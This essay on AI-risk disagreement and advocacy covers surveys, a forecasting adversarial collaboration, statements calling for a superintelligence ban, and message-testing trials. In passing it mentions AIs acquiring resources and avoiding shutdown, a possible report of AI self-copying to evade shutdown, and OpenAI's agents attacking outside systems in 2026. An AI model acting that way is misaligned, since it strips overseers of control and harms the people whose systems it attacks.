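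Respondents who knew more about AI safety were more worried. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Fifteen percent of people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) thought humans could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

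Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Field's experiment gives the unfamiliarity theory little support. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and the data were too weak to show an effect. But the reading took only five minutes, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

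The survey also suggests that some people who would never build AGI base that view on a prediction. On a five-point scale, people who would never build it averaged 1.8 for the statement that people can always turn AI off, while those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4. Respondents' views on a moral question, whether some AIs might have welfare that people should care about, had little connection with their other answers. Both results fit the claim that people disagree because they make different predictions. But Field did not ask how good AGI would be if people could control it, so the survey could not detect a difference like the one between Ben and Clara.

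### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and superforecasters to discuss threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, particularly about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had changed the other's views much, even though the organisers rewarded both for sharing their best arguments.

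The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

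For eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online. Every two weeks, members of opposite groups met by video and summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring.

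Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. It is also not unusual for adversarial collaborations to change few minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one described some change of belief, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

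Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was a report from METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether such a report had appeared would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between the views of a typical pair.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance of severe harm from AI and the concerned group 40 percent. Much of their disagreement is about speed, since the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was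 2045.

Such a gap can survive so much discussion if people start with different assumptions. Robert Aumann proved that rational people must agree if they start with the same assumptions and all know one another's final estimates, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that people seldom start with the same assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. These assumptions are beliefs about the world, not values, but no single experiment can test them.

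Some forecasts that follow from people's views about AI can be tested. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Both groups predicted too late a date, though the experts came closer. Their better forecast about mathematics doesn't establish that their forecasts about extinction are also better.

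Koçak and colleagues cite this project as further evidence that values matter little, since participants had ample opportunity to reveal unstated values during months of argument. But the participants' task was to explain different probabilities of catastrophe, so they had little reason to discuss whether a good outcome was worth having. One sceptic thought that governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity as to a 25 percent chance, because both were "too damn high". On that view, people can make very different predictions and still agree about policy.

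### Evidence for different values

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but a substantial minority don't. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 579 people across two American samples and one Chinese sample. Between 66 and 70 percent said extinction within 100 years would be bad, 21 to 27 percent said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 percent said it would be good. Most respondents pictured a painful catastrophe, so the figures do not measure how many would accept a gentle replacement by machines.

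Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the people who would welcome AI replacing humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes ideas about AI succeeding humanity as gaining momentum. Its examples range from Faggella, who opposes human suffering, to Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI godhead. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the former congressman Brad Carson insists that he wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". He and Faggella could agree on every forecast and still want opposite things. Rosenberg and colleagues note that some of their participants might not have minded if AI displaced humans as the main force in the world, so one person who answered 2045 could have been dreading that year while another who gave the same answer looked forward to it.

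People also differ over how much risk is too much. In one of Coleman and colleagues' samples, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 percent, and thought it would have to reach 30 percent before prevention should be society's highest priority. In a separate experiment with 1,000 Americans, the researchers first asked some participants what this threshold should be for the death of everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but it hardly raised the priority participants gave to preventing extinction over health care or education. If people think about AI in the same way, convincing them that the danger is serious enough to act on may not change what they want done.

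A risk also looks different when one party takes it on behalf of everyone else. Suppose that launching a superintelligence would be a mistake, that ten companies could each do it, and that each has a 10 percent chance of misjudging the danger and going ahead. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one launches is about 65 percent. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, and a company that understands it should trust its own optimism less. The company also has to decide how far to defer to people who have not agreed to the risk, which is a moral question.

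People who work to reduce existential risk seem to differ from the public on future generations. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Someone who thinks mainly of the victims will see the biggest difference between the first two outcomes, while someone who thinks mainly of the lost future will see it between the last two, because survivors could rebuild. Only 23 percent of the British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order saw the bigger difference between the last two, whereas people devoted to reducing existential risk consistently did.

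But the public's answers depended heavily on what people were thinking about. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when the researchers described a wonderful future. Some apparent differences in values may therefore come from different expectations about the future, or from not having thought about it.

The most direct evidence that values drive opposition is about present-day AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that between 6 and 44 percent of Americans in representative samples opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents gave answers suggesting that better consequences would not change their minds. When the researchers tested some participants again 75 and 573 days later, those who had objected more strongly on moral grounds used AI less in a task where it would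 have helped them.

People with moral objections typically defended them in practical terms. If podcast guests do the same, a model that reads transcripts will record their moral objections as claims about causes. The findings about chatbots and similar tools may not apply to superintelligence, but they are a good reason not to treat the podcast study's 11 percent as the full extent of disagreement about values.

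### Jobs, money and friends

In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Self-interest could explain the difference between safety researchers, who have jobs because of the risk, and people in industry, whose companies have products to sell. It explains less well why academics, who mostly had no products to sell, were nearly as sceptical as people in industry. The survey also appears to have included only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry, because the averages for each group are whole numbers divided by seven or 14. People choose jobs that suit their beliefs, so a single survey cannot show whether the job or the belief came first.

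Social circles raise the same problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event at Harvard put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at 50.5 percent on average before it began. In 2023, AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2 percent on a similar question. The audience had chosen to come, and the event cannot have caused a difference that already existed.

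Friends and colleagues probably have some influence. For both groups in the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their peers would change their minds. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants more likely trusted their peers' reasoning and would take a change of mind as a sign of important new evidence.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suspected that people in AI safety have a motive to believe the risk is high, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by admitting that the risk is 2 percent. An executive with shares in an AI company has a motive to believe it is low. Either motive could make someone slow to change their mind, but neither shows that they are wrong.

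To measure these effects, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. They could record the risk estimates of people with job offers from AI companies, then compare how the estimates changed among those who accepted and those who declined. If estimates fell among those who accepted and stayed the same among the others, employment would be a plausible cause, though the new employees might also have learned something at the company. Researchers could also survey employees before and after they sold their shares.

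### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Researchers could randomly assign survey respondents to assume a risk of 0, 1, 5 or 25 percent, instead of asking for their own estimates, and then ask whether they would build superintelligence, wait or never build it. If people who disagree today gave the same answers once they assumed the same risk, their disagreement would be mainly about predictions, but if they still disagreed at zero risk, it would be mainly about values. Some respondents would not believe in zero risk, so researchers would also have to ask what risk they had in mind when they answered.

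The sceptics of 2023 said that theoretical arguments did not persuade them but that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 were arguably such a demonstration, so the institute could run another test by asking the same 22 people for new estimates and whether anyone should build superintelligence. If their estimates converged but their answers about building superintelligence did not, different values would be a likely reason. If neither converged, the cause could still be their different assumptions about how the world changes.

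Researchers running any such survey would have to tell respondents to assume that the machine would never escape control and that nobody could misuse it. Otherwise they would count objections like Nielsen's, which depend on a prediction about misuse, as differences in values.

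## Building coalitions among people who want different outcomes

Ben would build superintelligence once it was safer, and Clara would almost never build it, but they can sign the same petition today. Both would rather halt the present race than continue it, and the petition need not mention what should happen afterwards. Campaigners have based several joint statements on this kind of agreement, and in 2026 some of them began trying to build a movement on it.

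### What three statements asked for

The March 2023 pause letter asked governments to step in if AI companies would not stop voluntarily. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes the letter's main principle, that developers should build powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks will be manageable. The letter did not specify what should happen if nobody was confident after six months, or whether people should ever build machines smarter than themselves.

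The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 called for making extinction risk a global priority but did not specify any action. It could therefore be equally acceptable to an executive who wanted to build superintelligence before a more reckless rival and to a campaigner who wanted to close that executive's company. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff attribute much of the statement's news coverage to the company heads who signed it.

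The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that lasts at least until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

| | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Extinction risk from AI | Superintelligence |
| Demand | Pause training | Make the risk a global priority | Prohibit development |
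| Duration | At least six months | None given | At least until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| Left open | What follows the pause | What to do about the risk | Who decides, and whether the ban must then end |

People who want superintelligence later and people who never want it can sign together because of the words "not lifted before". Scientific consensus and public support are both necessary for ending the ban, but meeting these conditions does not guarantee that it will end. A signer who expects researchers to solve alignment in twenty years can support the ban and still expect that superintelligence could be built afterward. One who thinks nobody could control superintelligence can expect that scientists will never agree it is controllable, which would make the ban permanent in practice. One who would dislike even a safe superintelligence can hope that the public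 refuses, or campaign to keep the ban if the public agrees.

Signers disagree about whether they called for a ban. In the press release, Hardin quotes Stuart Russell saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Earlier in the same release, Max Tegmark says that experts "want to ban it". The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that imitates humans, grooms children and sells advertising, and says that this is what companies really mean by superintelligence. A government could stop these practices and still allow the systems Russell is worried about.

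The range of signers attracted much of the attention. They included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Others were the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and Meghan, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the musician will.i.am, the businessmen Richard Branson and Steve Wozniak, and five Nobel laureates. Religious signers included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes Moore as one of Trump's earliest supporters, and contrasts the list with the views of the White House, whose science adviser had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. The list makes it hard to call the demand partisan, but it doesn't show how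 much any signer would do to achieve it.

### Signing without agreeing

In the spring of 2023, for a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec asked some of the pause letter's first signers why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, including nearly every early signer connected with MIT. Thirty-seven contributed, and 21 of these gave interviews.

Almost none of the signers interviewed had much hope when they signed that the letter would lead to a six-month pause, and none was strongly confident that one was realistic. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Two of the signers were computer scientists who objected to the text itself. Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole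 letter.

The letter's signatories mainly wanted somebody to pay attention. Alan Winfield hoped to move regulators, and said a thousand signatures would make no difference without them. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave cautious companies "some cover", since a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Others wanted to warn the public. The signatories' own worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, concentrated power and environmental damage. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but he signed because "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

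Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample is small and biased, and it can't show how many of the letter's more than 50,000 signers thought the same way. But they interviewed people from the group that mattered most to the letter's credibility, the early expert signers, many of whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally. Readers could easily have assumed that these experts endorsed the letter's contents, though a signature shows only that someone thought it better to sign than to stay silent.

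### Why AI ethics scholars objected

Timnit Gebru and other AI ethics scholars severely criticised the pause letter, although she had wanted to start a "Slow AI" movement a year earlier. In a reply, Gebru and three colleagues who had written an earlier paper with her on the dangers of language models agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling machine-made media. But they thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these, and that the letter ignored harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. The extinction statement did not address that criticism, because it mentioned no present harm.

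Campos and Schiff also describe personal resentment. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, some ethics scholars asked why he had not done the same two years earlier, when Google pushed Gebru out after a dispute over a paper on language models. Campos and Schiff find it paradoxical that the safety community has stayed so close to the AI industry but has not allied with ethics scholars, who share more of its goals. They recommend starting with policies that both groups want, such as protecting public debate from manipulation.

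Gebru's reply shows that wanting the same next step is sometimes not enough. She also wanted AI to slow down, but signing would have meant endorsing an account of the danger that she thought helped the companies. The sentence calling for a ban in the 2025 statement avoids part of this problem because it gives no reasons, so people can sign it for their own.

### One demand or many

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to keep their coalition large by limiting what it demands. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, from their book's online supplement, they reject advice to campaign against AI in general for the sake of a simpler message, because someone who likes AI art or military drones may still want to prevent human extinction. They write that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity" and ask people who care about other AI issues to work on them separately.

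They compare this with the Cold War. The West and the Soviet bloc each considered the other a terrible threat, but both treated nuclear annihilation as a different kind of threat from defeat. They could therefore set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons without settling their other disputes. The comparison supports working with opponents, but those agreements let both sides keep their arsenals, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require several of the world's richest companies to give up their main ambition.

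A case from the same period fits their argument better. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, describes how campaigners in California drafted a referendum calling for a freeze on nuclear weapons and for spending the money on human needs instead. When polls showed the measure would fail, they removed the part about spending, and voters passed it.

Each added demand gives somebody another reason to refuse. Suppose a document has 33 principles and a typical reader has a 95 percent chance of accepting each one. If those chances were independent, about 18 percent of readers would accept all 33. The real share would be higher because opinions cluster. People also sign things they mostly reject, as Vardi's example shows.

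A short list of demands is easy to sign, but it gives a trade union or a parents' group little reason to spend its money and its members' time. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly earnest men with obscure slogans. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million.

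Alex McCoy, who runs outreach to the left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the AI safety movement can match its opponents' power only by joining people who are already angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety or data centres. He calls these problems symptoms and says the disease is a small set of billionaires with no guardrails. John Sherman, who campaigns on extinction risk, wants to approach that subject by "side roads". He imagines recruiting a family in Ohio whose father is uneasy about AI at his office, whose teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and whose local school has a data centre going up behind it.

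Both strategies are open to a wide range of people. They differ over whether the campaign should support a union's own demands in return for its opposition to superintelligence. If it does, it gains an ally with members and money, but it also has to defend those demands to people who oppose them.

### The pro-human coalition

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the narrow 2025 statement, tried the broader approach three months later, when it brought campaigners together in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, an account on the Institute for Family Studies' website. Progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president attended alongside supporters of Trump.

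The meeting produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published on 4 March. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists its five themes: human control, concentrated power, the protection of human experience, liberty and corporate responsibility. The institute wrote the preamble, which blames companies for a "race to replace" (Future of Life Institute, *Keep The Future Human*, 2026). A union can take that phrase to mean replacing workers, a church can take it to mean replacing family and faith, and a safety researcher can take it to mean replacing people in government and other positions of power.

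The Future of Life Institute's list of endorsers includes PauseAI and ControlAI, alongside Common Cause, which campaigns for democratic reform, and the Arizona Green Party. Individual signatories include Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, who has long criticized the technology industry, and Vardi, who had objected to almost every line of the pause letter three years earlier. Malo Bourgon of MIRI also signed, although his colleagues Yudkowsky and Soares advise against combining superintelligence with other issues. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the document but noted that its provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

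A longer list of principles also excludes some people. One principle is that AI should not have legal personhood. Matthew Barnett, who wants AIs to own property and make contracts, could hardly accept that. Anyone who thinks a conscious machine might deserve rights would also hesitate, even if they wanted superintelligence banned immediately.

The movement held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. The speakers included Sanders, Bannon and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*), as well as labour leaders and Hollywood actors (Combs, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington*). Sanders and Bannon both called for stronger oversight of AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Stronger oversight is a much weaker demand than the permanent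 ban on superintelligence that Sanders proposed eight days later. The American peace movement of the 1980s also looked for a minimum that its very different members could share, and this was "inevitably moderate", according to *Political Mobilization and the Peace Movement in 1980s U. S. Society*.

Humans First is a small coalition of left and right. McCoy works with the left, while another organiser, Joe Allen, used to be a correspondent for Bannon's podcast. Spitfire News reports that the group held nine town halls in less than a month, starting in the South, and that Allen promoted them on the podcast. Few AI safety organisations could have drawn the same audiences to these events.

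### Whether extinction would drop off the agenda

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement that takes up every cause will drop extinction risk. He told Transformer that demands that rally a crowd, such as a halt to new data centres, do not necessarily make good policy. He thinks the safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could damage both. When a coalition has to compromise, it may give up the demand that the fewest members care about. Extinction risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation.

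McCoy replies that Congress will deal with AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will shape the law. If the safety community stays away from popular politics, he says, "its concerns will be left out". The low ranking of extinction risk supports McCoy's argument as well as Leicht's, because advocates for a concern that few voters put first may need allies to get any attention.

So far, the coalition has kept superintelligence in its main document but often given it little prominence elsewhere. One of the declaration's principles repeats the 2025 demand for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support. But Hardin's announcement highlights the principle on personhood, labels for chatbots and criminal liability for executives, without mentioning superintelligence. The campaign group Ekō's petition for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* starts with Elon Musk and Sam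 Altman, then turns to spying, addicted children and energy bills, and mentions human survival only in passing. A separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and whose founders include a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, lists five areas of work. They include designing "safe, open, and fair" AI systems and encouraging demand for better products, but none is specifically about superintelligence.

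This looks like the beginning of what Leicht fears, but Sanders is a counterexample. He had spent decades attacking billionaires and came to the issue of superintelligence through that kind of politics. He met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and by September he was proposing a stricter ban than either the 2025 statement or the declaration. One senator's example can't show how a coalition of unions and churches would respond to a law that protected jobs and children but did not restrict superintelligence.

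Working with more people also means being held responsible for what they say. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to direct its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

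### What happens after a moratorium

PauseAI wants development to resume once it can be done safely and under democratic control, while Stop AI wants nobody ever to build superintelligence. In the discussion of Tegmark's 2025 post about two camps, several people sympathetic to both groups called this difference irrelevant for now. One argued that no ban is sure to be permanent, since any ban can be lifted, and that it is misguided to argue over whether to stop for five years, twenty years or for good when nobody has stopped yet. Another added that if safe superintelligence turns out to be impossible, the two positions will amount to the same policy.

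Some people would rather build superintelligence carelessly than never build it. Suppose someone scores building it after a successful pause at 100, building it in the present race at 40, and never building it at 0. If *q* is the chance that a pause becomes permanent, the pause is worth (1 − *q*) × 100 to this person, who supports it as long as *q* is below 60 percent. A Stop AI campaigner who tells this person that the pause will never end gives them a reason to leave the coalition. Someone who scores "never" at 40 or higher, as many members of PauseAI presumably would, has no such reason, whatever the value of *q*.

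The disagreement also becomes harder to avoid once campaigners have to write a law. The 2025 statement could leave open who would end the ban, but a law has to either give someone that power or withhold it. It also has to specify what researchers may do during the ban. Stop AI wants the most capable existing models destroyed, whereas many people who want a pause hope researchers will use it to study such models and learn how to make later ones safe.

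Protest groups have split more over lawbreaking and personal attacks than over the distant future. Radical groups can still help more moderate ones, because a company that dislikes protesters at its doors may become more willing to talk to a calmer group. Campos and Schiff call this the radical flank effect and note that studies have found it harmful in some cases and helpful in others.

### Disputes in the nuclear disarmament movement

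The sociologist Robert Benford studied similar arguments among peace groups in Austin, Texas, during the 1980s campaign against nuclear weapons. In a 1993 paper, he distinguished three types of dispute. Diagnostic disputes are about what the problem is and who causes it, prognostic disputes are about what should be done, and frame resonance disputes are about how activists should present their case so that the most people will join.

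The Austin groups disagreed, for example, about whether to blame the arms race on deeper causes, such as the power of the weapons industry, or on particular policies and politicians. McCoy's claim that billionaires are the disease and Gebru's objection to the pause letter raise much the same diagnostic question about AI. PauseAI and Stop AI have a prognostic dispute. Sherman's proposal to approach extinction risk indirectly is about resonance, since he has not changed his mind about the danger. An activist who mistakes his kind of argument for a diagnostic one may accuse an ally of no longer caring about extinction when they disagree only about what to tell the public.

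Benford found that such disputes occurred throughout the movement and both harmed and helped it. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) explain in *Infighting and Insurrection* that the arguments used up some groups' resources and halted their work, but energised others. They caused splits, but also drew some members closer together and led groups to divide the work, making different cases to different people. Benford also found that when a group extended its message to new issues to attract supporters, it could set off fights about ideological purity and about which group the issue belonged to. The pro-human coalition runs the same risk each time it adds a principle.

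William Gamson examined 53 American protest groups active over a 150-year period and concluded that splits were associated with failure. But he counted only formal breakaways, as Ghaziani and Kretschmer point out, so his result is weak evidence about groups that argue but stay together. Failure may also make groups more likely to split. Benford's study covers only one city and cannot show whether the movement would have achieved more with fewer arguments.

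Organisations that demand little of their members and let them belong to rival groups seldom split, while those that insist on strict principles tend to produce factions. An open petition demands almost nothing of its signatories, which helps to explain how Bannon and Rice could both sign one. Stop AI demands far more, since its protesters risk arrest.

People who leave a coalition sometimes keep campaigning in a group of their own. When the National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, decided in its early years to support abortion rights, a group of conservative members from Ohio left and formed the Women's Equity Action League. The League gave women who were uncomfortable with such polarising issues another place to campaign. PauseAI and Stop AI may likewise each recruit people who would not join the other.

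## What campaigners tell the public

Members of a coalition can leave their hopes for superintelligence out of a petition, but whoever speaks for them at a town hall has to say why AI is dangerous and what should happen next. Suppose the speaker, Ben, wants superintelligence once it is safer. He could say so and lose the listeners who never want it. He could warn about extinction without saying what should follow a pause. Or he could talk only about jobs and children's use of chatbots, and hope that people who join over these issues will later support limits on superintelligence.

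AI safety groups have only recently tried to reach large audiences. They now recruit people who already have a following on YouTube or TikTok, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, April 2026). The videos on ControlAI's own channel drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Some of the videos these groups back leave out the direst forecasts and show how fast AI is improving or how existing systems misbehave.

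### Which harms move people to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to test how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports the findings. On the researchers' scale of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

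The group's Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, says that polls keep finding most people are worried about AI, yet few join a campaign. The group therefore planned to measure people's opinions, what they said they would do, and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining an organisation.

The index seems to give the top harm 100 and rate the others against it, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. This scaling can make modest differences look large. Suppose 20 percent of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 30 percent after reading about the environment and 21.4 percent after reading about extinction. An index of the gains would give the environment 100 and extinction 14, although the two groups differ by less than nine percentage points.

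Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening, and on behalf of others, especially those they felt responsible for. The essay argues that a hypothetical superintelligence gives people none of these motives. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest that extinction is also a weak message because people avoid thinking about their own death, struggle to imagine very rapid change, and see nobody to rescue in a story where everyone dies.

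The last of these problems may come partly from how campaigners tell the story. An AI that killed everyone would kill the listener's children, and most parents feel responsible for their children. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier message test in which the most compelling story was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, even though that story was invented and the others came from news reports. Timing may matter too. Social Change Lab noticed more anger about child safety in the week of a scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok. Months after the trial, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, so loss of control may feel less remote now.

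Still, messages about extinction also did poorly in a second test. Trippenbach and colleagues tried out messages on 1,063 people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best, although jobs came well behind the environment in the British trial. Campaigners therefore have better evidence for avoiding extinction messages than for using any particular alternative.

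The entrepreneur's essay also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But marching takes far more effort than signing a petition. The townspeople also wanted something local officials could grant, while the marchers wanted an international agreement.

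It is less clear whether people who mobilise over immediate harms will help to restrain superintelligence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits climate campaigners with linking immediate harms, such as traffic pollution, to the long-term danger. Both have the same cause, so burning less petrol reduces both. Blocking a data centre likewise limits the computing power available for advanced AI, but a rule about children's chatbots may not slow superintelligence. The essay argues that campaigns over narrow harms can still leave behind independent testing, incident reporting and oversight, which governments also need for the most advanced systems. It calls this overlap its least proven claim.

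One person who spent about a year at PauseAI thinking about this strategy eventually rejected it. They had expected people who joined for any reason to accept the extinction argument in time, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. This might fail with people like one reader of the entrepreneur's essay, who would join a movement against AI's visible harms but not one focused on extinction risk. The reader thinks the arguments for that risk are wrong and help companies advertise their products.

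### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

AI ethics scholars have a different objection to the extinction message. They argue that it distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants in every group worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

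*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. The experiments tested how a few headlines affect individual readers, who can easily hold two worries at once. Newspapers have limited front-page space, though, and parliaments have limited time for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the result leaves open whether talk of extinction draws funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. Many ethics scholars complain that it does.

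Hoes and Gilardi measured worry and Social Change Lab measured willingness to act, so their results are compatible. A campaigner who talks about extinction can probably make listeners more worried without making them care less about bias or jobs. Getting them to act on that worry seems harder.

### ControlAI's case for saying it outright

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying campaign, divides advocacy into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them to act. In February 2026 he argued that persuasion is the easiest step, because people already care about staying alive. Most of the lawmakers he meets have never heard of superintelligence or of the risk that it could kill everyone. He thinks most policy groups mistakenly treat persuasion as the hard part, so they worry about seeming respectable and avoid the subject of extinction.

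Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians could not listen to talk of extinction and binding rules, and some advised it to stick to current issues. It went ahead anyway, briefing over 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year. In that time, 112 lawmakers endorsed its campaign statement. Alfour also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

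If all 112 endorsements came from those briefings, up to three in four of the lawmakers briefed gave their support. That is strong evidence against the experts' warning, though lawmakers who accept such a meeting are probably more receptive than others. It is weaker evidence that the campaign will change the law, because the lawmakers who endorsed the statement agreed that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security but called only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which Britain's government had already promised.

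One commenter doubted that the endorsements meant much. By the commenter's count, only 35 came from the 650 members of the House of Commons, and the rest came from the Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter looked up five of the MPs at random and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. The same month, 33 MPs signed a motion about protecting children from chatbots, so a few dozen signatures on a critical statement about AI may not be hard to get. Another commenter said that passing a law that stops companies making a great deal of money, unlike signing a vague statement, would require lawmakers to accept the underlying argument.

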